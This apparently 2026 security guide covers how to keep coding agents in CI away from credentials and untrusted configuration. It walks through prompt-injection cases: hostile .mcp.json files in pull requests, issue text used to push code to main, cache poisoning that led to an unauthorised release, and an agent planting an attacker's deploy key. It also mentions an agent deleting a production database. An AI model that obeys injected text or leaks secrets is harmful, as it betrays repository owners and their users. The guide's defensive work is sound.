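The second check is fairly new. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Providers v2* listed it as future work, and OpenShell did not yet use a credential's destinations to restrict which requests could receive that credential. Companies with an older OpenShell installation should test the check before relying on it.

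### The same compromised agent in three set-ups

Suppose that issue 17 contains a prompt injection and the agent follows it. All three set-ups have the same sandbox and egress rules, and the agent can reach GitHub. The broad token never expires and lets the agent administer 40 repositories, while the narrow one lasts an hour and only lets it read `example/shop` and comment on issues there.

| | Broad token in the environment | Proxy with the broad token | Proxy with the narrow token and the rules above |
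|---|---|---|---|
| What can the agent copy out? | The token and the code in 40 repositories | The placeholder and the code in 40 repositories | The placeholder and the code in one repository |
| What can it do during the session? | Anything the token permits, and so can an attacker who receives a copy | Anything the token permits, but only through the proxy | Read one repository and comment on one issue |
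| What remains possible afterwards? | Using the token until somebody revokes it | Using any new access the agent created | Reading the copied code and whatever the agent posted |

The proxy with the broad token prevents theft of that token, but not much else. During the session, the agent could add a deploy key (an SSH key for one repository) that belongs to the attacker, and revoking the original token would not remove that key. Some services also issue new tokens through their APIs and return them in the response, where the agent can read them. Rules should therefore block any request that creates keys, tokens or users.

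Even the last set-up permits a leak. If outsiders can read issue 17, the agent can paste private code into its comment.

In designs with a session token, the agent could copy out the token too. 21st.dev's *Security & limits* says that a token stolen from its sandbox works only with its credential proxy and expires before the sandbox can. An attacker who can reach the proxy could still use the token until it expires, so the proxy should accept connections only from the sandbox.

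A service can also send the real credential back, for instance in an error message that repeats the request's headers. Docker's proxy masks secrets supplied through its experimental option when they appear in responses, including in some encoded forms. Docker warns that the masking can't catch every transformation of a secret and doesn't cover WebSocket messages.

### Hiding a credential doesn't limit its authority

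The main objection to credential proxies is that an agent can do just as much damage with a credential it can't see. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, a June 2026 post from Permit.io, distinguishes isolating the host from isolating authority. Host isolation limits how far a malicious process can get on the machine, but not what it can do through ordinary APIs with a valid login.

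On this view, moving the credential to a proxy does not solve the more serious problem, because the proxy adds the credential to any request that matches its rules, whether the request came from the developer's task or an attacker's instructions. The service receives a valid login in both cases and carries out the deletion.

Permit.io has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells software for authorising such actions, but the argument is correct and the documentation for proxies supports it. LangChain states that when its proxy signs requests with an AWS role, all of the role's permissions apply. An agent whose storage folder is read-only can therefore still change the files in it through the AWS API if the role permits it.

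In the PocketOS deletion, the agent could not have used the Railway token if the token had been in a proxy that didn't supply it to the agent's sandbox. But if the task had required access to Railway, the proxy could have added the token to the deletion request as well as to the requests the task needed.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Narrow, short-lived tokens are the most reliable remedy, because the service enforces their limits even if the proxy is misconfigured. A proxy also makes short lifetimes more practical, since it can switch to a new token without restarting the agent. Open SWE, a coding agent that runs in LangSmith sandboxes, creates a short-lived GitHub token outside the sandbox and passes it to the proxy.

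In LangSmith, each such update replaces the proxy's whole configuration, so a script that sends only the new token also deletes the list of allowed hosts. The sandbox can then reach any public host, unless LangSmith's restricted egress applies to the organisation.

LangSmith can instead fetch a credential from a company's own service when it's needed. Its request identifies the sandbox and usually the user who created it, so the service can return a token limited to what that user may do. If the service fails, LangSmith rejects the agent's request.

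Method and path rules can block individual operations that a token would permit. Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* gives the example of blocking refunds at Stripe, a payment company, while leaving other requests available. Codex gained similar controls on 20 May 2026, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI MITM Hooks*. These rules work well when the method and path describe the operation, but many APIs don't work that way:

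- GraphQL APIs usually receive every operation at one path, with the details in the request's body. zdavison, who published a small agent sandbox, restricts GitHub by path but still permits `/graphql`, which can also change data. Blocking it would break many `gh` commands. Railway's API uses GraphQL too, so a path rule could not have distinguished changing a domain from deleting a volume.
- OpenShell can read GraphQL operations, but some requests contain only the ID of a stored query. An administrator has to block those requests or register what each ID does.
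- The path of a Git push names the repository but not the branch, so branch rules on GitHub have to protect `main`.
- A request to start a deployment job doesn't show what the job will do. If the agent has edited the job's script, the same request can have a completely different effect.

Proxies can also limit how often an agent makes requests. OneCLI applies these limits before it adds the credential. They help when an agent is stuck in a loop, but at PocketOS a single request caused the damage.

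Human approval can cover operations that can't be judged by rules. Permit.io proposes letting agents read freely, checking the scope of ordinary writes, and requiring a person's approval for merges and deployments. The reviewer should see the exact operation, its target and its parameters, and any change to them should cancel the approval. Approving each operation this way is much safer than approving a whole session.

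Approvals can still cause the fatigue described earlier, and a request to merge a pull request looks the same whether the change is harmless or not.

### SSH, databases and signed cloud requests

Replacing a placeholder works when the credential is text in a web request, but an SSH client proves its identity by signing a message with a private key. Docker therefore forwards the developer's SSH agent into the sandbox, where any process can use it to log in wherever the network policy permits.

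As of December 2026, Docker turns SSH agent forwarding on by default, though its newest type of sandbox package has to request it. Companies that don't need forwarding should set `ssh.agentForwardingEnabled` to off. Most agents can use Git over HTTPS instead, which lets the proxy supply a token limited to one repository.

Database connections usually use their own protocols as well. LangSmith passes PostgreSQL traffic through unchanged, so any password the database needs has to be inside the sandbox. sproxy instead makes the database connection itself, using a read-only account if the company configures one. The agent receives the address of the proxy's connection but not the password.

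Another option is a custom tool. The agent calls an MCP server, which passes the request to a service that holds the password outside the sandbox. The service can offer a few fixed queries instead of the whole database, which limits what the agent can do as well as hiding the credential. However, someone has to write and maintain the tool.

AWS requests contain a signature calculated from the request's contents and a secret key, so a proxy that supplies the key has to sign the request again. Claude Code, LangSmith and OpenShell can do this, but with limits. In Claude Code, administrators must mask the key's ID and its secret together, or AWS rejects the request. Streaming uploads and presigned URLs (links with a signature built in) fail with masked keys.

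For Google Cloud, LangSmith supports the `gcloud` tool and direct web requests, but not Google's client libraries that look for credentials automatically. A build script that uses one of those libraries will fail inside the sandbox even though `gcloud` works.

### The proxy as a target

A break-in at the proxy could expose every credential it holds. A proxy for model requests can also control the agent by changing the model's responses, including the commands the agent runs. Permit.io's post cites research by Obsidian Security on LiteLLM, a widely used gateway for model requests. The researchers started with low-privilege access, became administrators and forged tool calls to agents such as Claude Code.

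The proxy must therefore run where the agent can't change its program, settings or memory. Docker can fetch a credential by running a command on the host, such as a script that queries a password manager. If the script is in a folder the sandbox can write to, the agent could change it and have Docker run the new version outside the sandbox. Docker recommends keeping such scripts, and everything they load, out of those folders.

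A proxy also needs to handle credentials that the agent supplies itself, such as the attacker's API key in the Cowork attack. A proxy that only replaces placeholders could let a request with such a credential through. OpenShell has a special address for model requests, where it removes any credential sent from the sandbox before adding the company's, according to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level*.

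Administrators can test a proxy with a temporary token and an empty repository:

1. Print the token's variable inside the sandbox. Only the placeholder should appear.
2. Make a permitted request and check that it succeeds.
3. Send the placeholder to a company test server that the network policy allows but the credential rule doesn't. The real token should not arrive.
4. Try to delete the repository through the proxy. The request should fail.
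5. From outside the sandbox, try the same deletion with the real token. If it succeeds, only the proxy's rules were protecting the repository, and the token needs a narrower scope.

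## Trust decisions in CI when nobody is there to answer

A developer at a terminal can refuse a trust prompt. In a headless run nobody sees the prompt, so a default setting determines whether the agent trusts the repository it opens. Until spring 2026, Claude Code's GitHub Action and Gemini CLI both trusted it by default, even when a stranger had written the files. Google fixed this by changing the default, while Anthropic kept the default and changed which files the agent reads.

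On GitHub, a workflow is a scripted pipeline stored in the repository, and an action is a packaged step that workflows can reuse. A pull request proposes merging the author's latest commit, called the head, into a base branch such as `main`. Anyone can send a pull request to a public repository because the head may come from a fork, which is a copy of the repository under the author's own account.

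### How a pull request could start its own MCP server

Claude Code Action runs Claude Code on pull requests and issues, for example when a maintainer mentions `@claude` in a comment. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), the action checked out the pull request's head, read `.mcp.json` from it, and always turned on `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, the key that approves every server a project defines. An attacker could put a server definition in a pull request and wait for a privileged user or an automatic trigger to start the action. The server would then run on the runner and could read the workflow's secrets.

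The security company Tenable reported the flaw on 12 February 2026. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) records that an automated first review classified it as a configuration issue. Anthropic reopened the report the same day, later rated the flaw medium severity, and confirmed on 24 March that it had released a fix.

The code comments in Anthropic's fix confirm that headless Claude Code acts on a folder's configuration before any tool permission applies. The fix leaves this behaviour in place and adds some steps before Claude Code starts:

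1. The action fetches the base branch. If that fails, the run stops.
2. It deletes `.claude`, `.mcp.json` and three other configuration paths from the working folder.
3. It copies the same paths back from the base branch. A path that doesn't exist there stays deleted.

The attacker's `.mcp.json` is gone before Claude Code looks for one, and the team's own reviewed servers still load. This is more robust than blocking dangerous keys one at a time, as Anthropic has done on workstations, because it also covers newly discovered keys in those files.

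By April 2026 the action also restored the repository's top-level `CLAUDE.md` file, but not those in subfolders, which Claude Code also reads. These files can't start a process, but they can carry a prompt injection. A GitHub user, mahangu, proposed covering them too, and the proposal was still open in May. The action also leaves ordinary project code unchanged, so an agent that runs a pull request's tests is running code from the pull request's author.

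OSV gives the first fixed version as 1.0.74, and Tenable gives 1.0.78. Requiring 1.0.78 or later satisfies both.

### Whether the TrustFall claim still holds

Adversa published TrustFall on 7 May 2026, six weeks after the fix. In it, Utevsky describes the official action as exposed and shows a test in which a planted secret left a GitHub runner seconds after the workflow started.

| | Advisories for the action | TrustFall |
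|---|---|---|
| Version | Action before 1.0.74, or 1.0.78 by Tenable's account | Claude Code 2.1.129, with no version given for the action |
| Trigger | A privileged user or automatic trigger runs the action on a pull request | CI runs the action against a branch with a hostile `.mcp.json` |
| What the evidence supports | Pull requests could run code on the runner before the fix | Headless Claude Code starts a folder's servers without asking |

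Claude Code and the action have separate version numbers, so the Claude Code version, 2.1.129, doesn't show whether the test used a patched version of the action. The test is good evidence of how headless Claude Code behaves, which Anthropic's code comments confirm, but weak evidence that the current action is exposed on pull requests.

Utevsky's warning still applies in full to a script that runs `claude -p` on a pull request's files, and to any workflow that uses an old version of the action. It also applies when the action doesn't recognise a run as belonging to a pull request, because the action then skips the restore. For example, if someone manually starts a workflow on an unreviewed branch, that branch's configuration may load.

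A company can check its own logs for the line that the March version of the fix prints, which begins "Restoring .claude, .mcp.json" and ends "(PR head is untrusted)". If a pull-request run has no such line, administrators should assume that the proposed configuration loaded.

### The full action and the base action

Anthropic also publishes `claude-code-base-action`, which installs and runs Claude Code with whatever inputs the workflow provides. *Security*, Anthropic's guide to the full action, warns that the base action doesn't check who triggered the run or restore configuration from the base branch. According to the base action's README, the caller is responsible for both and must ensure that "the working directory and prompt are trusted".

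The base action is reasonable for a nightly job on `main`, but Anthropic directs users to the full action for pull requests, issues and outside comments. The names are easy to confuse, and Anthropic keeps a copy of the base action in a subfolder of the full action's repository. Reviewers therefore need to read the whole `uses:` line in a workflow.

### Gemini CLI's two flaws

Google's advisory of 24 April, listed in OSV as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), covers two flaws in Gemini CLI and its GitHub Action, with a combined severity of 10.0. Scanners may list the flaws as CVE-2026-12537, the number given in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*.

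Elad Meged of Novee Security found the first flaw. In headless runs, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder and loaded its settings and environment variables. A pull request could therefore execute code on the runner by setting variables in its `.gemini/` folder.

Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security found the second. In `--yolo` mode, which approves every tool call automatically, Gemini CLI ignored detailed tool allowlists, so a workflow meant to allow only the `echo` command allowed any command.

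*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how this affected Google. A Gemini workflow sorted new issues in the `gemini-cli` repository, and anyone could start it by opening an issue. In a copy of the repository's workflows, Pillar's researchers used an issue to push code to `main`. They had loosened the agent's instructions there, so the test shows how far a successful prompt injection could reach, but not how often one would succeed.

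Gemini CLI 0.39.1 fixed both flaws. Headless runs now require a folder to be explicitly trusted before they load its configuration, and the tool allowlist applies even with `--yolo`. The advisory warns that workflows that relied on the old behaviour may fail silently, so a job that finishes without an error may still have skipped its work.

The Claude flaw scored 5.3, partly because exploiting it required someone or something to run the action on the attacker's pull request. The two scores come from different versions of the scoring system, so the gap between them exaggerates the difference in danger.

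### One variable restores the old answer

Google's remedy depends on an environment variable that marks the current folder as trusted for the whole session. Under the advisory, teams set the variable right away if a workflow handles only trusted input, but harden the workflow first if it handles untrusted input. Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* gives the same two procedures.

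A team whose pipeline stops working after the upgrade will find the variable quickly. The hardening takes longer, and Gemini CLI can't check whether the team has done it. Google's *Modernize example workflows for trust and security*, which updates the examples that teams copy, sets the variable to `true` in all of them, including one that processes issues from the public.

The setting is defensible in that issue workflow because the untrusted input is the text of the issues, and trusting the folder doesn't give that text any more power. Google also removed shell tools from the example and limited the agent to reading files. But if someone copies the same line into a workflow that checks out a pull request, that pull request's `.gemini/` folder regains the power it had before the fix. Setting the variable in a runner image or shared template would make the folder trusted in every repository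 that uses the image or template. The variable should be set only in individual workflows, after someone has confirmed which files are in the folder.

The variable's name also needs checking, because the advisory and the examples use `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`, while the trust guidance and the August 2026 documentation use `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`. According to Gemini CLI, a headless run in an untrusted folder exits with an error if the Folder Trust feature is on, but the feature is off by default. Administrators should turn it on in the runner's user settings and confirm that a run without the variable stops.

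The second fix also had a gap. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that Gemini CLI 0.46.0 read the allowlist only from `tools.core`. Google's issue workflow still used an older key, `coreTools`, which Gemini CLI ignored without a warning. With no allowlist in force, `--yolo` approved every tool again. Google had introduced its main fixes by 17 June, six days after the report, but other companies may still have the old key in workflows they copied earlier.

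### `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`

The event that starts a workflow determines whose workflow file runs and whether the job receives secrets. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how this works for pull requests from forks.

| Event | Workflow file and default checkout | Access on a fork's pull request |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` | The proposed merge, including the author's changes | Read-only token and no other secrets |
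| `pull_request_target` | The default branch | Secrets and a token that can have write access |
| `issue_comment` | The default branch | Secrets and a token that can have write access |

With `pull_request`, an outsider can rewrite the whole workflow and gain little, because runs from forks don't receive the repository's secrets. An agent normally needs an API key to call its model, so it can't run on a fork's pull request this way. Teams then switch to `pull_request_target` to get the key and set the checkout step to fetch the pull request's head, which puts untrusted files in a privileged job's working folder. Any later step that runs those files, or loads configuration from them, gives the pull request's author access to the secrets.

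GitHub has tightened both halves of this mistake:

- GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) made the event always use the default branch, from 8 December 2025. Before that, an outdated workflow on another branch could run.
- In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its checkout action, which refuses to fetch a fork's pull request under `pull_request_target`, and under `workflow_run` when a pull request started the chain. GitHub scheduled the same change for older supported versions on 16 July. Workflows pinned to an exact older version don't receive it.
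- GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would block the event unless a policy allows it. Private and internal repositories are exempt, so most company code gets no protection from this rule.

None of these changes covers an `issue_comment` workflow that fetches the pull request, even though maintainers often start agents by commenting. Tenable's example of the Claude flaw used the `issue_comment` event.

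### Who may start a run

Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex action both require the person who triggers them to have write access by default, but each has options that weaken this rule. In Claude's action, `allowed_bots: '*'` admits every GitHub App, which Anthropic warns can include an outsider's App on a public repository. `allowed_non_write_users` admits people without write access, which Anthropic calls a significant security risk. Codex's action requires administrators to name each custom bot, according to OpenAI's *Security*.

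Some projects filter events before the agent starts. Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, has a Gemini workflow that skips pull requests from forks and responds only to comments from owners, members and collaborators. Google similarly recommends that a maintainer start each review deliberately.

Companies with many repositories can centrally control which people, roles, Apps and events may start workflows, using rules that GitHub (2026) introduced in June. An evaluate mode shows what a rule would have blocked, so administrators can find a forgotten release job before the rule stops it.

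Restricting who can start a run doesn't make the pull request safe. A maintainer who types `@claude review this` may not have read it, and CVE-2026-47751 could be exploited when a trusted person did that. The restriction does limit how often an attacker can try, and it prevents strangers from using up the company's model budget.

### A workflow that loads only reviewed configuration

Anthropic recommends checking out trusted code at the top of the workspace and putting the proposed files in a subfolder. This example does this for a review that a maintainer starts by adding a label. `COMMIT` stands for the full ID of a commit the team has reviewed, and each action has its own ID.

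```yaml
on:
  pull_request_target:
    types: [labeled]                              # 1
permissions:
  contents: read
  pull-requests: read
jobs:
  review:
    if: github.event.label.name == 'agent-review'
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@COMMIT             # 2
      - uses: actions/checkout@COMMIT             # 3
        with:
          ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
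          path: pr-head
      - run: |                                    # 4
          rm -rf pr-head/.claude
          find pr-head \( -type l -o -name 'CLAUDE*.md' \) -delete
      - uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@COMMIT   # 5
        with:
          anthropic_api_key: ${{ secrets.ANTHROPIC_API_KEY }}
          github_token: ${{ secrets.GITHUB_TOKEN }}
          prompt: Review the proposed changes in pr-head.
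          claude_args: >-
            --add-dir pr-head
            --allowedTools "Read,Grep,Glob"
```

1. Someone has to add the label, and the action then checks that this person has write access. New commits don't start another run by themselves.
2. With no `ref`, this step checks out the default branch. Claude Code finds its settings and MCP servers here, in code that the team has already merged.
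3. This step puts the proposed files in `pr-head`. It uses the commit from the moment somebody added the label, so the author can't swap in different code while the job is waiting.
4. Claude Code can still pick up instruction files from subfolders, so the job deletes them. It also deletes symbolic links, which could lead the agent to files elsewhere on the runner.
5. The action runs at a fixed commit. The arguments let the agent read and search files, and give it no shell command to run the proposed code with.

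Current versions of the checkout action will block step 3 on a fork's pull request. A June 2026 copy of Anthropic's guide includes the same step without an exception, and GitHub doesn't mention an exception for subfolders. The team would have to add `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout: true`, which GitHub recommends only if nothing executes the files. This workflow meets that condition until someone adds a test step or a shell tool, so reviewers should check for either whenever it changes. A public repository also needs a policy that allows the event.

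The CVE shows that Claude's action has sometimes checked out pull-request branches itself. Running `git log -1` in a temporary step after the agent will show whether the default branch is still checked out at the top level of the workspace.

The example deals only with trust. It doesn't cover where to store the API key or what to do about the token that the checkout step saves to disk. A separate job would have to post the review.

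### Making unapproved actions fail

On a workstation, an agent can ask the user about a tool that isn't on its list. In CI, nobody is there to answer, so it is safer to refuse the tool. Automatic-approval modes allow it instead, and they are tempting because a refused command can stop a job halfway through. If a review needs one more command, the team should add that command to the list instead of approving everything.

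The ignored `coreTools` key shows why the list needs a test. A team can change the prompt on a temporary branch to request a harmless command that the list doesn't permit, such as `date`. The log should show that the agent program refused the call, since a refusal by the model doesn't count here either. The test is worth repeating after upgrades, because the key Lisichkin found had stopped working without any change to the workflow.

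### Reviewing and pinning the configuration

Taking configuration from the default branch moves the risk to the merge. If a colleague approves a large pull request without noticing a new entry in `.mcp.json`, the next agent run will load it as reviewed code.

Utevsky recommends a check that fails whenever a pull request adds or changes that file, so that somebody has to review the change. GitHub's `CODEOWNERS` file can do this with less friction, by requiring a named team's approval for changes to particular paths. This works only if the branch's settings require code-owner approval. The paths should include `.mcp.json`, `.claude/`, `.gemini/`, `.codex/`, instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, and `.github/`, which contains the workflows and can contain `CODEOWNERS` itself. Reviewers should also read any script that a hook or server definition runs.

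Pinning an action to a commit, like pinning an MCP server's version, keeps out unreviewed changes but also delays fixes. According to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), workflows that used the moving tag `@v1` received Anthropic's fix automatically, while those pinned to a vulnerable version kept the flaw. The advisory appeared on 10 June, eleven weeks after the fix was released, so a team that had pinned a vulnerable version and waited for a public warning stayed exposed throughout that period. Pinning is still the better choice if a tool such as Dependabot proposes updates and someone merges them within days.

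Pinning an action to a commit may not pin everything it runs. Google's action installs the latest Gemini CLI by default, even when the action itself is pinned. Setting `gemini_cli_version` pins the CLI too, but that version then has to be updated separately.

### Codex and Copilot

OpenAI's guidance for its Codex action treats `AGENTS.md` and similar files from a pull request as untrusted input, so the two-folder layout suits Codex as well. OpenAI also recommends making Codex the last step in a job, because it may leave processes running or change Git hooks and other actions' files that a later step would execute. Further work can go in a new job that receives only Codex's output.

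The guide doesn't specify whether a headless Codex run loads `.codex/config.toml` from a folder that nobody has trusted. GitHub's June rules can control whether Copilot may start workflows, but not whether Copilot CLI treats a folder as trusted once it is running. TrustFall tested Copilot's trust prompt on a workstation, but the only agent it tested in CI was Claude Code.

Companies that use either agent in pipelines can test whether it trusts a repository's configuration when nobody is there to approve it. They set up a test repository whose configuration defines a local MCP server that only creates an empty file. The administrator runs the agent headlessly on a clean runner with no secrets, using the same version and options as the real pipeline. If the file appears, the agent started the server without approval, and the workflow has to keep unreviewed configuration away from the agent.

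### Reviewing before or after the merge

Utevsky's simplest advice is to run Claude Code in CI only on code that people have already reviewed and merged. This protects against hostile configuration in pull requests, even if the vendor's list of restored files is incomplete, and it doesn't require a subfolder, labels or special checkout options.

It also removes most of the value of a review agent. Before the merge, the author can fix a bug with another commit, but afterwards the bug may already be in a release, and somebody has to revert the change while colleagues build on it. The human reviewer would also have to approve the change without the agent's comments.

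For most teams, having an agent review code before the merge is worth keeping if the agent only reads files and takes its configuration from the default branch. Agents that deploy software or hold production credentials should run only after the merge.

It is harder to decide where to run an agent that has to run the proposed tests. One solution is to run the tests in an ordinary `pull_request` job without secrets, then let the agent read the results in a separate job. GitHub advises treating files from the first job as untrusted, because the pull request author's code could have written anything into them. For a first-time contributor to a public repository, a maintainer can read the change before adding the label. Reading it takes a few minutes and often makes the agent's review unnecessary.

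## Keeping secrets and write access away from the agent in CI

Loading only reviewed configuration stops a pull request from starting its own MCP server, but the agent still has to read the pull request. It may also read issues and comments, which anybody can write on a public repository. If a prompt injection in that text works, the damage depends on which secrets the agent can reach and what it can change.

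### What the processes in a job share

In GitHub Actions, giving a secret to a single step of a job doesn't reliably hide it from an agent that runs in another step. A job's steps run one after another on the same runner, normally under the same user account. If an earlier step logs in to a cloud provider and leaves a login file on the disk, the agent can read it. On Linux, a process can often also read the environment variables of other processes under the same account.

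GitHub considers this shared trust domain a feature for ordinary automation, because steps can easily build on each other's work. But unlike a conventional script, which does what its author wrote, an agent chooses its actions during the run, partly based on text from strangers.

Runners usually have unrestricted network access as well. In its March security roadmap, GitHub (2026) said that attackers repeatedly steal over-permissioned credentials through such access, and announced plans for enforceable network limits on runners.

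A separate job is a much stronger boundary than a separate step. On GitHub-hosted runners, each job gets a fresh virtual machine, and the workflow can set permissions and secrets for each job separately. A self-hosted runner may keep its disk and background processes between jobs, so a process the agent started could still be running when a later job uses a powerful token. Companies that run agents on such machines should rebuild them after every job.

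### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for deciding what to separate. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

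An attack needs all three properties. The injection arrives through A, reaches something valuable through B and does its harm through C. If a task requires all three in one session, Meta's rule is that the agent must not work autonomously and needs a person to approve its actions or another reliable check.

Meta based the rule partly on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in CI, also applies the trifecta to pipelines. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state, so it covers an agent that deletes a release without sending anything to an attacker.

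Meta applies the rule to a session (one continuous conversation with the model), while Microsoft applies it to a whole workflow. Microsoft's version is safer for CI because one job's text output can carry an injection into the next job.

The rule only addresses the worst results of prompt injection. Meta notes that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The PocketOS agent, for example, could have deleted the database while following the rule.

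### Applying the rule to three workflows

| Workflow | Untrusted input | Secrets or sensitive systems | Changes or outward communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling issues in a public repository | Yes, from anyone | **Given up:** the agent sees only public content | Choosing from a few labels |
| Reviewing pull requests in a private repository | Yes, from the pull request's author | Private code | **Given up:** the agent drafts a review, and somebody approves it before a separate job posts it |
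| Releasing a package automatically | **Given up:** the agent reads only merged code and maintainers' text | The publishing credential | Publishing the package |

Even a seemingly harmless task like issue labelling can be open to manipulation. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example adapted from a workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository. An agent read each new issue and chose labels in one job, and a second job applied them. The agent never held the token that could change issues, but the second job accepted whatever the agent returned, so the issue's author could influence which labels were applied.

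The second job should therefore treat the agent's answer as untrusted. This version, for a workflow that asks for one label, accepts only three values:

```yaml
apply-label:
  needs: choose-label
  runs-on: ubuntu-latest
  permissions:
    issues: write
  env:
    GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
    GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
    ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
    LABEL: ${{ needs.choose-label.outputs.label }}
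  steps:
    - run: |
        case "$LABEL" in
          bug|docs|question)
            gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$LABEL" ;;
          *) echo "Label refused"; exit 1 ;;
        esac
```

The issue number comes from GitHub's record of the event, so the agent can't choose a different issue. The label reaches the script through an environment variable, because text pasted directly into a script could run as a command.

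In the pull request review described in the previous section, the agent could access the job's token and the model key. Setting `persist-credentials: false` on both checkout steps stops them from saving the token to disk. The model key is harder to remove because Claude Code needs it to call the model. Without a proxy, the team should use a separate key for this workflow, with a low spending limit. Microsoft recommends one key per workflow and an alert for unusual use.

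Untrusted text can easily enter the release workflow through the release notes. If the agent writes them from pull request titles, it reads text written by strangers in the same session that holds the publishing credential. To avoid this, an earlier job without the credential can draft the notes for a maintainer to check.

A shared cache can also connect two workflows that each look safe. Wang and colleagues cite Snyk's analysis of an incident called Clinejection, in which a prompt injection in an issue led to a poisoned GitHub Actions cache. A release workflow used the cache, which let the attacker publish an unauthorised package. Release jobs should build without caches that an issue or pull request agent can write to.

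Wang and colleagues searched 13,392 public workflows for flaws of this kind and confirmed 496 as exploitable, or 3.7%. Of these, 343 were previously unknown. The researchers reported 187 to maintainers, who had accepted or fixed 24 by the time the study came out. They also examined 1,033 reusable actions listed or described as AI-assisted and found that only 21 had a setting to control who may start the agent. That low count is a little misleading, because 301 of the actions didn't use a language model.

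### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows is an open-source tool that builds this separation into each workflow. The user writes the task in a Markdown file, with the permissions in a header, and the tool compiles it into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the tool left public preview on 28 October 2026 and is available on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans. It can run Copilot, Claude, Codex and Google's Antigravity.

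The agent's job still runs on one virtual machine, but the tool divides it into containers.

| Container | What it does | Secrets it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reads the repository and drafts changes | None by default |
| Firewall | Lets the agent contact only the domains on a list | None |
| Model API proxy | Adds the model key to the agent's requests | The model key |
| MCP gateway | Starts MCP servers in their own containers and passes tool calls to them | The MCP servers' credentials |

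The proxy doesn't check which program in the agent's container is using the model key, so malicious code there could run up a bill. A default limit stops each run at 1,000 AI Credits, or $10.

The gateway needs access to the runner's Docker engine to start the servers, so an attacker who took control of the gateway could reach much more than the MCP credentials. For this reason, GitHub's *Security Architecture* (May 2026) lists the gateway among the trusted components that the whole design relies on.

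Coding agents also need compilers and other tools that are already on the runner. In March 2026, GitHub described a setup that gave the agent read-only access to the runner's whole disk, with empty folders hiding selected paths. The May documentation describes a mode that shares only some system folders but lets the agent read and write the runner's home folder. Cloud and package tools often save logins there, so a workflow shouldn't log in to anything before the agent starts. The fake-credential test described earlier works here too.

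GitHub's gateway also limits untrusted input. On public repositories, it shows the agent only content from owners, members and collaborators by default. A workflow that sorts issues filed by strangers has to relax this filter, and should then have no access to private data. The filter works on the agent's tool calls, so workflow authors shouldn't assume it also removes issue text that the workflow copies into the prompt.

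### One comment from draft to publication

Suppose a customer opens issue 17 in `example/shop` to report a crash, and a workflow asks the agent to suggest a likely cause. The header of its Markdown file contains these lines:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
  copilot-requests: write
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
```

The agent has permission to read code and issues but not to write to issues, and `copilot-requests` lets it use the model. Under `safe-outputs`, the author declares which changes the agent may propose, in this case a single comment. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), dated 1 October, and the May documentation describe what happens next.

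1. A first job checks whether the person who triggered the run is allowed to. A second cleans up the issue's text, for example by removing links to domains that aren't on the workflow's list.
2. The agent reads the issue and the code, then calls a tool named `add_comment` with its draft.
3. The server behind that tool checks the draft's format and adds it to a file. It has no access to GitHub's API, so nothing appears on the issue yet.
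4. When the agent finishes, the job searches its files for known secret values and masks them. It then uploads the file with the draft as an artifact, which is how GitHub Actions passes files between jobs.
5. A detection job gives the draft to another AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets and malicious changes. This agent has no write access. By default, the workflow stops if it finds a threat.
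6. A final job, with permission to write to issues, downloads the draft. It cleans the text, confirms that there is only one comment, and posts it on issue 17 with a note identifying the workflow.

By default, the final job takes the issue number from the event that started the run, so the agent can't redirect the comment to another issue unless the author has set the target to `*`. Authors can also require a reviewer before the final job starts, or set `staged: true` to preview every change without making any.

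The limits on the type, number and target of changes are the most dependable part of this process because ordinary code enforces them. The detection job depends on a model's judgment. It normally uses the same AI engine as the first agent and reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so a trick that works on the first agent might also work on the second. According to GitHub's specification, an agent may still write a plausible but inappropriate comment that stays within all the limits.

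A team can also weaken the design through its own configuration. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover custom jobs or write permissions granted directly to a workflow. GitHub warns that custom steps and integrations need their own review. Reviewers should search each workflow's header for any `write` permission and ask what needs it.

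### Removing secrets instead of filtering them

In June 2026, Microsoft reported that Claude Code's file-reading tool lacked the protection applied to its shell commands and could expose a workflow's secrets. Anthropic fixed the problem in version 2.1.128.

A filter has to cover every way of reaching a secret, including tools the vendor adds later. If the secret isn't on the machine, a new tool can't expose it. The output masking in step 4 looks for exact values, so it catches a key the agent has copied into a log by accident but may miss one the agent has altered. Masking is a useful last check, but publishing and deployment credentials belong in a job that doesn't run an agent.

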